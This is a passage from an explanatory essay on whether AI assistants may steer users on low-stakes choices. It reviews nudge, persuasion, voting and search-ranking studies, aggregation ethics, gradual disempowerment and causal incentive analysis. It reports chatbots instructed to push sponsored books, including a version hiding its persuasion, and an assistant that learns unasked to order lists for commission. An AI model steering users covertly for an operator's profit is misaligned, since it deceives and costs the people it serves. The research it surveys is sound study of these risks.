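That calculation is probably generous, because the ten nudges would be versions of one message about one choice, and these are likely to differ less than nudges taken from hundreds of unrelated studies. Some of the spread in the literature also comes from how researchers measured the outcome. The largest effect in the data, *d* = 3.08, comes from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Everyone who finished the main dish got the same maximum score, which made the standard deviation unusually small and inflated *d*. Replication Index puts the effect at about 0.80 when it is measured by the calories in the whole meal.

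Governments have tested nudges on a much larger scale than academics have. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared published academic trials with 126 trials run by two "nudge units" in the United States, teams that use behavioural science to improve government services. The nudge units' trials covered 23 million people. Nudges raised the share of people who took the intended action by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the academic trials and 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials. The nudge units shared all their results, so selective publication did not inflate their average. Selective publication of small academic trials explained about 70% of the gap, and differences between the nudges themselves explained most of the rest.

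According to an earlier draft, DellaVigna and Linos (2020), a typical group had 484 people in the academic trials and about 10,000 in the nudge units' trials. The draft also includes forecasts people made before seeing the results. The median forecast for the nudge units was 4 points, but forecasters who worked on nudges themselves came close to the actual result, at 1.95.

We can learn little from this evidence about how easily Dana could be steered from one bakery to another. The nudge units sent letters asking people to re-enrol in a savings plan and postcards asking them to repair their homes. These matters are important to the people concerned, and acting on them takes effort. Dana is going to a bakery anyway, and switching to the other one takes almost no effort, so we would expect her to be much easier to steer than a homeowner with a leaking roof.

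### Defaults

A better comparison is the default, the option a person gets if they do nothing. DellaVigna and Linos excluded changes of default from their comparison, and Szaszi and colleagues named defaults as an exception to their pessimism. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of *d* = 0.68, again with wide variation. An effect of that size would move an even split to about 75%, so Dana's 80% is high for a default but not absurd. Publication bias may also have inflated the 0.68.

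Defaults can work because accepting them takes less effort, or because people treat them as advice. *Default as advice*, an occasional paper from the Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, tried to separate the two. In an online experiment, 1,076 people made hypothetical decisions about how their pension fund should invest sustainably and handle interest-rate risk. Preselecting an option raised the share who chose it by 19 to 28 percentage points, from a baseline of 45–50%. When the experimenters removed the suggestion that the preselected option was a recommendation, the rise was still 11 to 22 points. The effect was smaller each time without the suggestion, but not by a statistically significant amount. So some of the effect seems to come from people avoiding effort, and some may come from people trusting the default as advice.

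Dana may take the first bakery on the assistant's list because she can't be bothered to read on, or because she thinks the assistant put it first for a reason. The operator is using her lack of interest in the first case and her false belief about whom the assistant works for in the second. If she trusts the order of the list, learning about the commission might be enough to end the effect.

The pension experiment suggests that people can be easy to steer even on matters of great importance to them. Pensions matter a great deal, but most people have no settled view on how a fund should handle interest-rate risk. The choices were hypothetical, though, so nobody's pension was at risk. People who scored low on financial literacy seemed to follow the preselected option more. People may be easy to steer because they lack a settled preference, which is common when little is at stake but also when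 the question is difficult.

### Do strong preferences resist?

When preferences are weak, more people are close to indifferent, so the same push should move more of them. Suppose that putting B first has the same effect on customers as making B ten cents more attractive. It will then move everyone who prefers A by less than ten cents. If the preferences of a hundred customers are spread evenly from €1 in favour of A to €1 in favour of B, five customers will switch to B. If they are spread evenly over only twenty cents in each direction, twenty-five will switch.

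This conclusion comes from reasoning rather than measurement, and it assumes that the push is worth ten cents to both groups. If people pay more attention when more is at stake, the push would be weaker for the first group and the difference would be even larger.

*Are experienced people affected by a pre-set default option* (Löfgren, Martinsson and colleagues, 2011) reports an often-cited experiment on people who knew the subject well. It used the registration form for a 2008 conference of environmental economists in Gothenburg. The form asked participants who were flying in whether they wanted to pay to offset their carbon emissions, at €10 for flights from within Europe and €40 for flights from elsewhere. Each form randomly preselected paying, not paying, or neither.

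Among the 240 participants, 43.2% paid when paying was preselected, 39.3% when not paying was preselected, and 46.8% when they had to choose with nothing preselected. These differences could easily be due to chance. Löfgren and colleagues compared this result with the large effects others had found among less experienced people, and concluded that defaults matter less as people gain experience.

The experiment is too small to support that conclusion by itself. With about 80 people in each group, it had a good chance of detecting a default effect only if the effect was at least about 22 points. An effect of 15 points, which would be large by most standards, would probably have gone undetected. The experiment also had no comparison group of inexperienced people filling in the same form. And experience isn't the same as a strong preference, since an environmental economist can know a great deal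 about carbon offsets and still not care whether she buys one for €10.

The two prices provide a rough test of whether the default's effect depends on the stakes. Among people asked for €10, 54.7% paid when paying was preselected and 50.0% when it wasn't. Among those asked for €40, the figures were 14.3% and 21.2%, so the default seemed to reduce payment. But only 86 people were asked for €40, and they were flying to Sweden from another continent, so they may differ from the Europeans asked for €10 in many other ways.

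*Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), a review of research on emotion and self-regulation, reports a more direct finding. According to the work it summarises, people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours, not on whether they decide quickly or carefully. That fits the argument about customers near indifference. A nudge can move someone toward a bakery she already likes, but it will rarely send her to one she dislikes. The finding also suggests that thinking harder wouldn't protect Dana much, since she likes B almost as much as A.

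### A chatbot with books to sell

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the closest experiment so far to Dana's case. In it, 2,012 regular eBook readers in the United States chose a book from a real catalogue of about 5,500 titles, expecting to receive the one they chose. The experimenters had marked a fifth of the books as "sponsored" at random, so sponsorship was unrelated to a book's quality or the reader's tastes. Readers who ignored the promotion would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time, and anything above that was the effect of the promotion.

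In one experiment, 22.4% of readers picked a sponsored book when they used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top. The share was 26.8% among readers who used a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, and 61.2% among those whose chatbot was instructed to persuade them to take sponsored books. Labelling the books as sponsored lowered the 61.2% figure only slightly. The chatbots ran on five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the results didn't differ significantly between them.

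Compared with the neutral chatbot, the persuasive one won over nearly half of the readers who would otherwise have picked an unsponsored book. In the example, the assistant redirects three in five of the errands that would otherwise have gone to A. So the size of the effect on Dana is realistic, but it is doubtful that list order would produce it. Putting a book first on a list had very little effect on which book readers chose, and what the chatbot said swayed them. Order might affect Dana more, since she has only two options and likes them almost equally, whereas the readers presumably had some idea of which kinds of book they enjoy.

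Salvi and colleagues also looked at how the chatbots persuaded people. The chatbots almost always praised the sponsored books warmly, often tied them to what the reader had said about herself, and rarely made things up outright. The methods most closely associated with success were attaching warnings to unsponsored books and describing them so flatly that they sounded dull. The chatbots also wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. The chatbots chose their own methods, so we can't be sure these caused the result. But the pattern resembles the assistant that mentions B's new rye loaf every week and never mentions A's.

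Only 22.3% of readers who faced the persuasive chatbot said afterwards that they had sensed any bias, though those who had could usually say which books it favoured. Another version of the chatbot had instructions to hide that it was persuading anyone. It was less effective, with 40.7% picking a sponsored book, but only 14.6% sensed any bias. An operator more worried about complaints than sales might prefer this version.

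These readers had little at stake, judging by their own choices. After they had picked a book, Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 instead of it, and about two-thirds took the dollar, so most valued the book at less than that. In a pilot, almost everyone took $2. The readers weren't quite as indifferent as Dana.

The offer also gives a rough idea of how much readers lost by being steered. Those who had faced the persuasive chatbot kept their books about as often as the others did. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots created genuine conviction. The readers may also have found one book about as good as another, and so lost little by being led to a different one. The supermarket shoppers praised jam they had rejected a minute earlier, which is a reason not to read too much into conviction. With about 400 readers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of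 several percentage points.

Finally, the experimenters told the readers which books had been sponsored and offered them the dollar again. Among those who had used a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. Some may have concluded that the book was worse than the chatbot had claimed. Others may have cared how the choice came about, as Dana might care about the commission. Among readers who had used the neutral chatbot, and so had no sales talk to discount, the share still fell by 3.2 points. It fell by only 1.2 points among users of the search page, which could be chance. This is weak evidence that people hold a chatbot to a different standard from a search page, and that a few of them will give up something small to act on it.

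### Skilled persuaders and larger questions

The best evidence on how far a capable system can move people when it tries hard comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a policy for the United Kingdom on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

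People who talked to an AI system moved about 14 points further toward the position it argued for than people who chatted about something unrelated. Ordinary people paid to persuade moved people 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, 8.3. The debaters had researched the topics in advance and could win up to £1,000. When 43 of them came back after practising against the AI that had beaten them, they moved people 9.7 points.

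Quantity explains much of the difference. The AI systems wrote almost 300 words per message with hardly any delay, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages as short and slow as a debater's, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how much it persuaded people than the number of accurate claims was. People could barely tell whether the claims they read were true.

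These were not low-stakes subjects, yet 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. But the ratings had no consequences for the people giving them. The debaters had also chosen the policies they expected to argue for most successfully, so people's views on these policies may have been unusually easy to change. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the topic, at 7.0 points against 5.4.

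In the fourth experiment, people who had earned a £1 bonus could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had talked about something else, those who talked to an AI system gave about 21 pence more, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. The small sum at stake makes this experiment closer to Dana's errand than the policy experiments are, though the persuaders were arguing openly for a cause that many people already support.

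The effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy views had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The conversations about Save the Children had no detectable effect on a new decision about giving four and a half months later.

A typical policy conversation in these experiments lasted 14 minutes, and Dana won't spend that long discussing where to buy bread. In a sentence or two, an assistant can't present the large amount of information that made the AI so persuasive. It probably doesn't need to, since her preference is worth only ten cents to her.

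AI can also influence people without arguing with them. In an experiment published in 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant whose suggestions favored one side. Their posts leaned the same way, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Here, too, the subject mattered, but the writers had no personal stake in their answers. Most people would notice if a chatbot tried to change their mind, but an assistant that completes their sentences seems only to be helping them say what they think.

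### In everyday use

Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret than evidence from experiments, where the experimenter picks the system and the topic. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) links a volunteer panel's conversations with AI assistants to the same people's searches and browsing. It reports that assistants can move people toward the brands the assistants mention, including people who had shown no earlier interest in those brands. One would expect these people to have the weakest preferences. But nobody assigned the mentions at random, and a person who asks an assistant about running shoes may already be about to look at some, so the effect could be smaller than it appears.

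In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied everyday conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic. Two of the four authors worked there. Most of their data come from 1.5 million conversations in one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really her own, or act in ways that didn't fit her values. Another version of Claude rated the conversations, almost always within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale.

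Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might seriously distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and less than 1% of those about software. In some of these cases, users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and sent them unchanged. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more approval than average.

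Dana's errand and others like it would not show up in this study. Sharma and colleagues define values as deep guiding principles and exclude shallow preferences. Their scale for distorted actions rates help with low-stakes tasks as "none". To identify harm that had already happened, they relied on signs such as regret, which people are unlikely to return to a chat to express over a loaf of bread. These choices are sensible for a study of serious harm, but they mean that the low rates it found are not evidence that small steers are rare.

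### Easier to move, or less likely to object?

People had little to lose in the experiments with books and with the £1 bonus. The studies of savings plans, pensions, policies and serious harm to Claude's users concern larger matters, though people in the pension and policy experiments risked nothing by their answers. Both groups of studies found some large effects and some small ones. A default on a pension question moved more people than the order of a list of books did, and a persuasive chatbot moved more people than either.

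These comparisons can't show what difference the stakes make, because the studies also differ in their methods, topics and participants. None of them randomly varied how much people cared while keeping the method of steering the same. Salvi and colleagues list financial stakes among the things future experiments should vary. The best reason to think that low stakes make people easier to move is still the argument that more people are close to indifferent when little is at stake. The finding that nudges work on people who already wanted the option gives this argument some support.

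The evidence is better that people rarely object, because they can't object to steering they don't notice. Fewer than a quarter of the readers sensed any bias in a chatbot pushing particular books as hard as it could. Even after learning everything about the steering, most of those who had kept their book rather than take a dollar made the same choice again. That doesn't show they approved, since someone can resent being steered to a book and still prefer it to a dollar.

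An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would first measure how strongly each person prefers one product to another, for example by asking what discount would make them switch. An assistant would then steer a random half of the participants toward the product they like less, and the researchers would compare people whose preference is worth ten cents to them with people whose preference is worth several euros. Afterwards they would tell everyone about the steering and offer them a small payment to allow similar steering again. If steering moved 30% of the people with the weaker preference and 15% of those with the stronger one, about 1,400 participants, fewer than Salvi and colleagues recruited, would be enough to detect the difference.

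If the steering moved both groups equally but only the second group refused the payment, low stakes would just make people less likely to object. If it moved far more of the first group, and they refused the payment as often as the second group did, the operator could steer people like Dana most easily on choices they seem not to care about, and it would be wrong to treat their silence as consent.

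## When do many small steers add up to something large?

Steering Dana earns the operator €0.30 an errand, which would hardly pay for the work of setting it up. But suppose the assistant has 10 million users who each have a bakery A and a bakery B nearby and run one errand a week. If they all respond as Dana does, the reordered list moves 10,000,000 × 0.3 = 3 million visits a week from A to B. The users lose 10,000,000 × €0.03 = €300,000 a week, and the operator earns an extra €3 million. Over a year, the users lose €15.6 million and the operator earns an extra €156 million, although the average user loses only €1.56.

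### Why accidents cancel out

Before the assistant changed the list, each user was in effect tossing a coin. Ten million independent tosses would send about 5 million people to B each week, with a standard deviation of √(10,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 1,600. Chance would rarely move the total by more than two standard deviations, or 0.03% of all visits. The steer moves it by nearly 1,900 standard deviations.

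The assistant has this effect because it steers everyone toward the same bakery, not because it influences each person unusually strongly. Suppose instead that every user has a different friend who plans her errands and pushes as hard as the assistant does, toward a bakery he has picked at random. Each user now goes to the bakery her friend picked 80% of the time, so she is influenced as much as Dana is. But the total stays near 5 million and still varies by only about 1,600. The gains and losses also cancel, because users whose friends favour A come out three cents ahead and the others three cents behind.

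When one system pushes everyone the same way, the individual effects add up instead of cancelling out. This can happen even if the system favours neither option over time. If the assistant tossed one coin each week to decide which bakery to list first for all its users, neither bakery would do better in the long run, but every week one would get 8 million visits and the other 2 million.

If A and B are two chains, A loses three-fifths of its customers because of the steer, and some of its branches will probably close. The three-cent figure assumes that both bakeries stay open and keep their current prices. If A closed, B could raise its prices. An extra €0.20 a visit would cost 10 million customers €2 million a week, nearly seven times what the steer cost them directly. People who would have crossed town for A's rye loaf, and whom no list could have steered elsewhere, would also lose it.

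### Votes

An election also depends on a total, and a small push in one direction can decide a close one. Many people are easy to sway on whether to vote, even if they care who wins, because one vote rarely changes the result.

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment that included every American adult who opened Facebook on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. About 60 million people saw a message that encouraged them to vote, linked to a list of polling places, and had a button for telling friends that they had voted. It also showed the faces of up to six friends who had already pressed the button. Another 611,000 people saw the same message without the faces, and 613,000 saw no message. The researchers then looked up 6.3 million of these users in public voting records.

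Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the faces than among those who saw no message. The version without faces had no measurable effect. Bond and colleagues estimated that the message brought out 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through close friends of the people who saw it, together about 0.14% of the voting-age population. For comparison, they noted that George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

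These totals are uncertain. The 0.39-point estimate had a standard error of 0.17 points, so the direct effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 9,000 to 110,000 votes. The estimate for friends, which accounts for most of the 340,000 votes, was barely statistically significant.

Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election. Turnout was 74.08% among people assigned to receive the messages and 73.91% among those who weren't, a difference that could be due to chance. After adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010, the researchers estimated an effect of 0.24 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44) and a total of 270,000 extra votes. Reminders usually have less effect in presidential elections, which people consider more important. The estimate was lower than in 2010,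 but the difference was not statistically significant.

One complaint about the 2010 experiment was that people hadn't consented to it. National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook* pointed out that everyone had taken part "unwittingly". Another complaint was about what Facebook could do next. The experimenters chose at random who would see the message, so the extra votes presumably went to both parties and largely cancelled out. The New Republic's *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out* imagined the company using what it knew about people's politics to remind only one candidate's supporters, so that all the extra votes went to the same side. If each reminder raised the chance of voting by 0.39 percentage points, reminding about 138,000 of a candidate's supporters in Florida would have produced 537 votes. The people with most reason to object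 would be those who never got the reminder, and they would have no way of knowing about it.

Showing reminders to only some people could determine who hears about an election. In *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)*, an experiment with a simulated Facebook page, 55 of 267 people said they knew about a coming special election before they saw reminders, and 131 said so afterward. Among 267 people who saw no reminders, the number rose from 44 to 50. But people who have heard of an election may well not vote in it.

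### Search rankings

Search engines could influence which candidate people prefer as well as whether they vote. In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five randomised experiments with 4,556 participants in the United States and India, in which the order of the search results favoured one candidate. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later study in the same series, reports that the biased rankings shifted the preferences of between 20% and 80% of undecided voters without their knowledge. The highest figure holds only for some demographic groups, according to *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* In one experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, the 8.6% of participants who recognised the bias moved further toward the favoured candidate, on average, than the rest did.

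These effects are much larger than the effect of list order on the eBook readers, possibly because the readers knew what kinds of book they liked, whereas undecided voters were looking for help. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* offers another possible explanation. Most searches are for simple facts, such as the capital of a state, and the right answer is nearly always at the top, so people learn to trust the top result and go on trusting it when the question has no right answer.

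These percentages can't be applied directly to a real election. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, for example, reports a shift of 44.1% among 208 people who spent about four minutes with a simulated search engine. Real voters have weeks to make up their minds, and hear from campaigns, newspapers and relatives. Much of the supporting evidence also comes from the same research programme. But even a far smaller effect could matter. If a tenth of 10 million voters are undecided and a biased ranking moves one in fifty of them, it moves 20,000 votes.

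*The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* argues that search rankings are an exception to the usual reason for not worrying about political persuasion, which is that each side's efforts partly cancel the other's. A candidate can answer an opponent's advertisement with another advertisement, but can't answer a ranking that only the search company controls.

### Can an imperceptible contribution be wrong?

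The operator could reply that it has barely affected any of its users, so it can't have done anything seriously wrong. The best-known argument against this reasoning is in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (McMahan, 2021) retells it with slight changes. A thousand torturers each have one victim. Each presses a button that gives his victim a thousand electric shocks at once, for eight hours. Each shock is too weak to feel, but together they are agony. Then each torturer instead presses a button that gives one imperceptible shock to each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer exactly as before, but now no torturer makes any of them feel noticeably worse. If effects that nobody can notice can't make an act wrong, none of these "Harmless Torturers" acts wrongly, which is absurd.

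Parfit thought the simplest explanation is that pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing. To support this, he imagined a thousand people who each pour a pint of water into a cart, to be shared among a thousand men suffering from thirst. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice. But a man who drinks a full pint is better off than one who drinks a tenth of a pint, which would be impossible if unnoticeable additions never relieved thirst. So changes too small to notice can still help or harm people. Each Harmless Torturer therefore causes a great deal of suffering, spread over a thousand people.

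Someone who insists that pain must be noticeable can answer differently, by judging the torturers on what they do together. The two answers lead to different verdicts when there is only one torturer. His victims are already in severe pain from natural causes, and he adds one imperceptible shock to each. He belongs to no group, so the second answer gives no reason to condemn him. Parfit concluded that he acts wrongly, asking in a later printing how it could matter whether a person adds to harm done by other people or by nature.

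McMahan agrees about the single torturer, but thinks the total amount of suffering can't be the whole explanation. He imagines a thousand "Inflictors", each of whom gives a barely perceptible shock to a thousand people whom nobody else shocks, so each victim feels only one slight pain. He assumes that the Harmless Torturers' shocks are also just strong enough to feel. Each Inflictor causes as much suffering in total as a Harmless Torturer does, but what she does seems much less wrong, even if she has five thousand victims. He concludes that the wrong also depends on how badly off the victims end up, since a Harmless Torturer contributes to agony and an Inflictor doesn't.

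The philosopher Shrader-Frechette (1987) preferred to handle such cases with probabilistic risk assessment, the method engineers use for rare accidents. This means asking how likely a small contribution is to do real damage, instead of whether anyone can feel it. If one in a hundred of the assistant's users has the mild allergy to B's bread from the earlier example, the steer sends 10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 30,000 extra allergic customers to B every week. The risk to any one user is small, but the operator can be almost certain that the steer is harming thousands of people.

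Most of the puzzle disappears when one system makes all the contributions. There is no group, so we don't have to decide whether a group can act wrongly when none of its members does. The operator is like the first kind of torturer, who gives all the shocks himself. It made one decision about the list, and that decision costs people €300,000 a week. We also don't have to decide whether an unnoticed loss is a loss, at least with money, because Dana is three cents worse off whether or not she notices.

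McMahan's Inflictors give the operator a partial defence, since taking three cents each from 10 million people seems less bad than taking €300,000 from one family. But some of the harm is concentrated, because each redirected customer contributes a little to the ruin of bakery A's owner. She has no right to anyone's custom and would have no complaint if B had baked better bread, but she has more of a complaint if B won by paying the customers' own assistants.

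The same puzzle arises when the small steers come from different companies. If Dana uses ten apps from ten companies, and each costs her three cents a day, every company can truthfully say that its own share is trivial. On McMahan's view, a company that knows about the others can't ignore them, because it is adding to a loss that is already larger than three cents.

### The same person, week after week

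Small steers by a single app can also add up. If Dana's assistant steers ten small decisions a day the way it steers the bakery trip, she loses €0.30 a day, or about €110 a year. Even a cap of five cents per steer would allow a loss of €182.50 a year.

Even if each steer brings one party a large gain and everyone else only a trivial loss, that isn't enough to defend the steers separately, because together they can leave everyone worse off. The blog post *Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012) includes an example from Parfit. It seems better to give one person another year of life, which is about half a million minutes, than to give a million other people one more minute each. But if a community of just over a million people faces this choice once for each member and always favours the one, everybody gains a year and gives up a million separate minutes, which is about two years. They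 all end up a year worse off.

The same can happen with promotions. Imagine a town of a million people, each of whom owns a small business. The assistant promotes each business once, which earns its owner €20,000 and costs every other owner three cents. Each promotion looks harmless because three cents is so little next to €20,000. But after a million promotions, each owner has gained €20,000 and lost about €30,000.

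The losses are harder to add up if the steering changes what Dana likes. Suppose that each visit to a bakery makes her value it half a cent more. Left alone, she would visit both equally often, and her ten-cent preference for A would survive. With the assistant steering her, she makes 0.8 visits a week to B and 0.2 to A, so B gains on A by 0.3 cents a week. After about 33 weeks she likes them equally, and soon afterwards she prefers B. From then on the assistant is sending her where she wants to go, so by her current preferences the losses have stopped, although they are still mounting by the preferences she had when she installed it.

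She may also get worse at deciding. If she no longer compares bakeries, she has less reason to learn about bread, and the less she knows, the more she has to rely on the list. Each steer could then be slightly more effective than the last.

Direct evidence about such long-term effects is thin. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with expert human persuaders in 2026, most of the AI's effect on policy views had disappeared five to ten months later, which suggests that opinions tend to drift back. But they measured the lasting effect of a conversation held months earlier, whereas an assistant can repeat its steer every week. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can produce increasingly large shifts in opinion. That finding concerns political views and other opinions rather than everyday tastes, such as which bread someone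 likes, and it doesn't show whether the shifts would last once the exposure stopped.

### Choices that only look small

The losses discussed so far have each been small, but a system that steers people only when it judges that little is at stake will sometimes judge wrongly. Dana might mention that she is free on Thursday and doesn't mind whether she goes to a film or a neighbour's party. If the assistant steers her to the film, she would miss meeting her future business partner at the party, which neither she nor the assistant could have foreseen.

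Suppose an assistant has 10 million users and judges ten decisions a day for each of them to be low-stakes. If 99.9% of these 100 million daily judgements are right, the remaining 100,000 decisions have higher stakes than it estimated. If the assistant changes the outcome of 30% of those, it changes 30,000 outcomes a day that somebody had good reason to care about.

Some of these people will be lucky. If half of them gain €200 and half lose €200, the average loss is zero, and an operator that looked only at the average would miss the harm to the 15,000 people a day who lose money. Other people's gains don't compensate them, so McMahan's point about how badly off the victims end up still applies. The gains may not offset the losses anyway, because a business with a good product has less need to pay for customers.

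### Gradual disempowerment

At worst, many small changes could add up to people losing control of their future. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without any AI system seizing power or trying to. They give two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. The first is that people influence them deliberately, for example by voting or by choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems depend on people to work, pay taxes and pass on ideas, so they can't neglect people's needs for long. This second reason is easier to overlook because it has always held.

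If AI takes over these roles, both kinds of influence weaken. Where a system already rewards something that is bad for people, AI may also pursue the reward more effectively than people did. The damage spreads because companies that grow rich by replacing workers can use the money to change laws and public opinion in their favour.

Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up around 70% of the US economy, and that people's everyday preferences guide most of what the economy produces. Without an assistant, Dana's choices give bakers little guidance, because they can't tell from her evenly split visits that she likes A ten cents better. But she would go to A more often if its bread improved a lot, which gives A a reason to improve it. When an assistant decides where 3 million weekly visits go, paying a higher commission may bring bakers more customers than baking better bread.

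Culture is harder to analyse in this way, because it shapes what people want in the first place. Kulveit and colleagues compare ideas to organisms that live on human hosts. Harmful ideas have often spread, but those that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. AI systems could create and pass on ideas while depending less on human hosts. They could also test variants much faster than people learn to resist the harmful ones, as social media companies already do to find what holds people's attention.

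Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, and may even be richer than before, but make a shrinking share of the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues concede that a culture that AI systems mostly produce and curate is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but worry that people would then find it much harder to change course if it went wrong. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even what they need to live, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

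Kulveit and colleagues respond to two objections. The first is that new technology has usually made people better off. They reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people needed for the rest. The second is that people would notice they were losing influence and stop it. They reply that a growing economy could hide the loss, and that anyone who refused to hand decisions to AI would fall behind competitors who handed them over. These replies explain how disempowerment could happen but don't show how likely it is. Competition, regulation and public anger also work against disempowerment, and the argument doesn't measure whether they are stronger than the forces driving it.

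*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people slowly lose power. The two may not go together so smoothly. Mass unemployment might lead to strikes, bans or a collapse in demand that halts AI development long before people lose control. It might also lead to a sudden crisis, which would be dangerous in a different way.

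The argument also depends much more on AI replacing people than on AI steering them. Perfectly honest assistants could still leave people with little to do and little bargaining power, and redirecting 3 million bakery trips wouldn't take away anyone's vote. Steering adds a way for people to lose influence over choices they still appear to be making. Nobody would have to plan this. Each company would only have to keep whatever earns more, as the software did when it tried both orders of Dana's list and kept the more profitable one.

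## Why would a system steer people unasked, and can training remove the motive?

Nobody told the software to steer Dana. It tried both orders of her list and kept the one that sent her to B because its earnings depended on where she went.

Yudkowsky argues in *User maximization* that if designers tell a system to maximise a quantity that depends partly on the user's behaviour, they have told it to optimise the user. His example is an AI that maximises the probability that it will carry out its user's instructions. It can raise that probability by becoming more competent, but also by getting the user to give it easier instructions. In a companion entry, *User manipulation*, he adds that any goal whose pursuit involves people gives a system a reason to influence them, unless its designers specifically prevent it. In his example, the reason would disappear if the formula for that probability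 treated the instructions as a constant, and several later proposals do something like this.

### Why small stakes attract steering

Low stakes make the problem worse, as the bakery example's made-up figures illustrate. Nobody has measured these quantities in a real system. Suppose the operator trains the assistant to maximise Dana's benefit plus *w* times the operator's income, both in euros, where *w* is how much a euro for the operator counts compared with a euro for Dana. A visit to A then scores 10.00 and a visit to B scores 9.90 + *w*, so the assistant scores higher by sending her to B if *w* is above 0.1. If A were worth €5 more to her than B, *w* would have to be above 5.

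An operator that sets *w* at 0.2 counts its customers' money five times as heavily as its own, and might consider itself scrupulous. Its assistant will still steer people to B whenever they prefer A by less than twenty cents. If a hundred customers' preferences range evenly from €1 in favour of A to €1 in favour of B, the assistant steers ten of them to B although they prefer A, and the other ninety to the option they prefer. Anyone who tested it only on customers with clear preferences would conclude that it served people faithfully.

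The size of the commission also matters. If a lender paid €1,000 for each mortgage, the same assistant would score higher by steering a borrower to a loan that was up to €200 worse for her. Dana is an easy target because she has much less at stake than the operator, not just because ten cents is a small sum.

Steering can raise a system's score even when nobody pays a commission. Suppose the assistant gets a point each time Dana takes its first suggestion, a seemingly reasonable measure of how good its suggestions are. It can earn more points by learning what she likes or by getting her into the habit of taking whatever comes first. If she had strong preferences, only learning them would work. Since she hardly cares, the habit may be easier to produce, and she has little reason to resist it.

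### Finding the motive in a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) showed how designers can look for such motives before they build anything. They draw a causal influence diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. It includes the system's decision, its score, and anything else that matters to how the decision affects the score.

A system has an instrumental control incentive, or control incentive for short, over a variable X if it can score better by influencing X. The exact definition compares two scores. *U* is the system's score when it acts optimally. *U*(X_d) is the score it would get if it acted the same way but X took the value that a decision *d* would have given it. The system has a control incentive over X if the expected values of the two scores differ for every optimal way of acting. The comparison isolates the part of a decision's effect on the score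 that comes from changing X.

Everitt and colleagues proved that the diagram allows a control incentive over X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to X and from X to the score. Designers can therefore check whether such an incentive is possible by tracing the arrows. In Dana's case, the order of the list affects which bakery she visits, and her visit affects the score, so the path exists.

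There can be no incentive without a path, but whether a path creates one depends on the numbers. At *w* = 0.1, for example, visits to A and B score the same, so the assistant gains nothing by influencing where she goes, even though the path is there. The diagram also looks the same at *w* = 0.2 and *w* = 5, so it can't show how strong an incentive is.

A more serious limitation for Dana is that the same path exists with an honest assistant. An assistant that puts A first because she would like it better also scores higher by influencing her visit. The test identifies what a system could gain by influencing, but people still have to decide which of those influences they object to.

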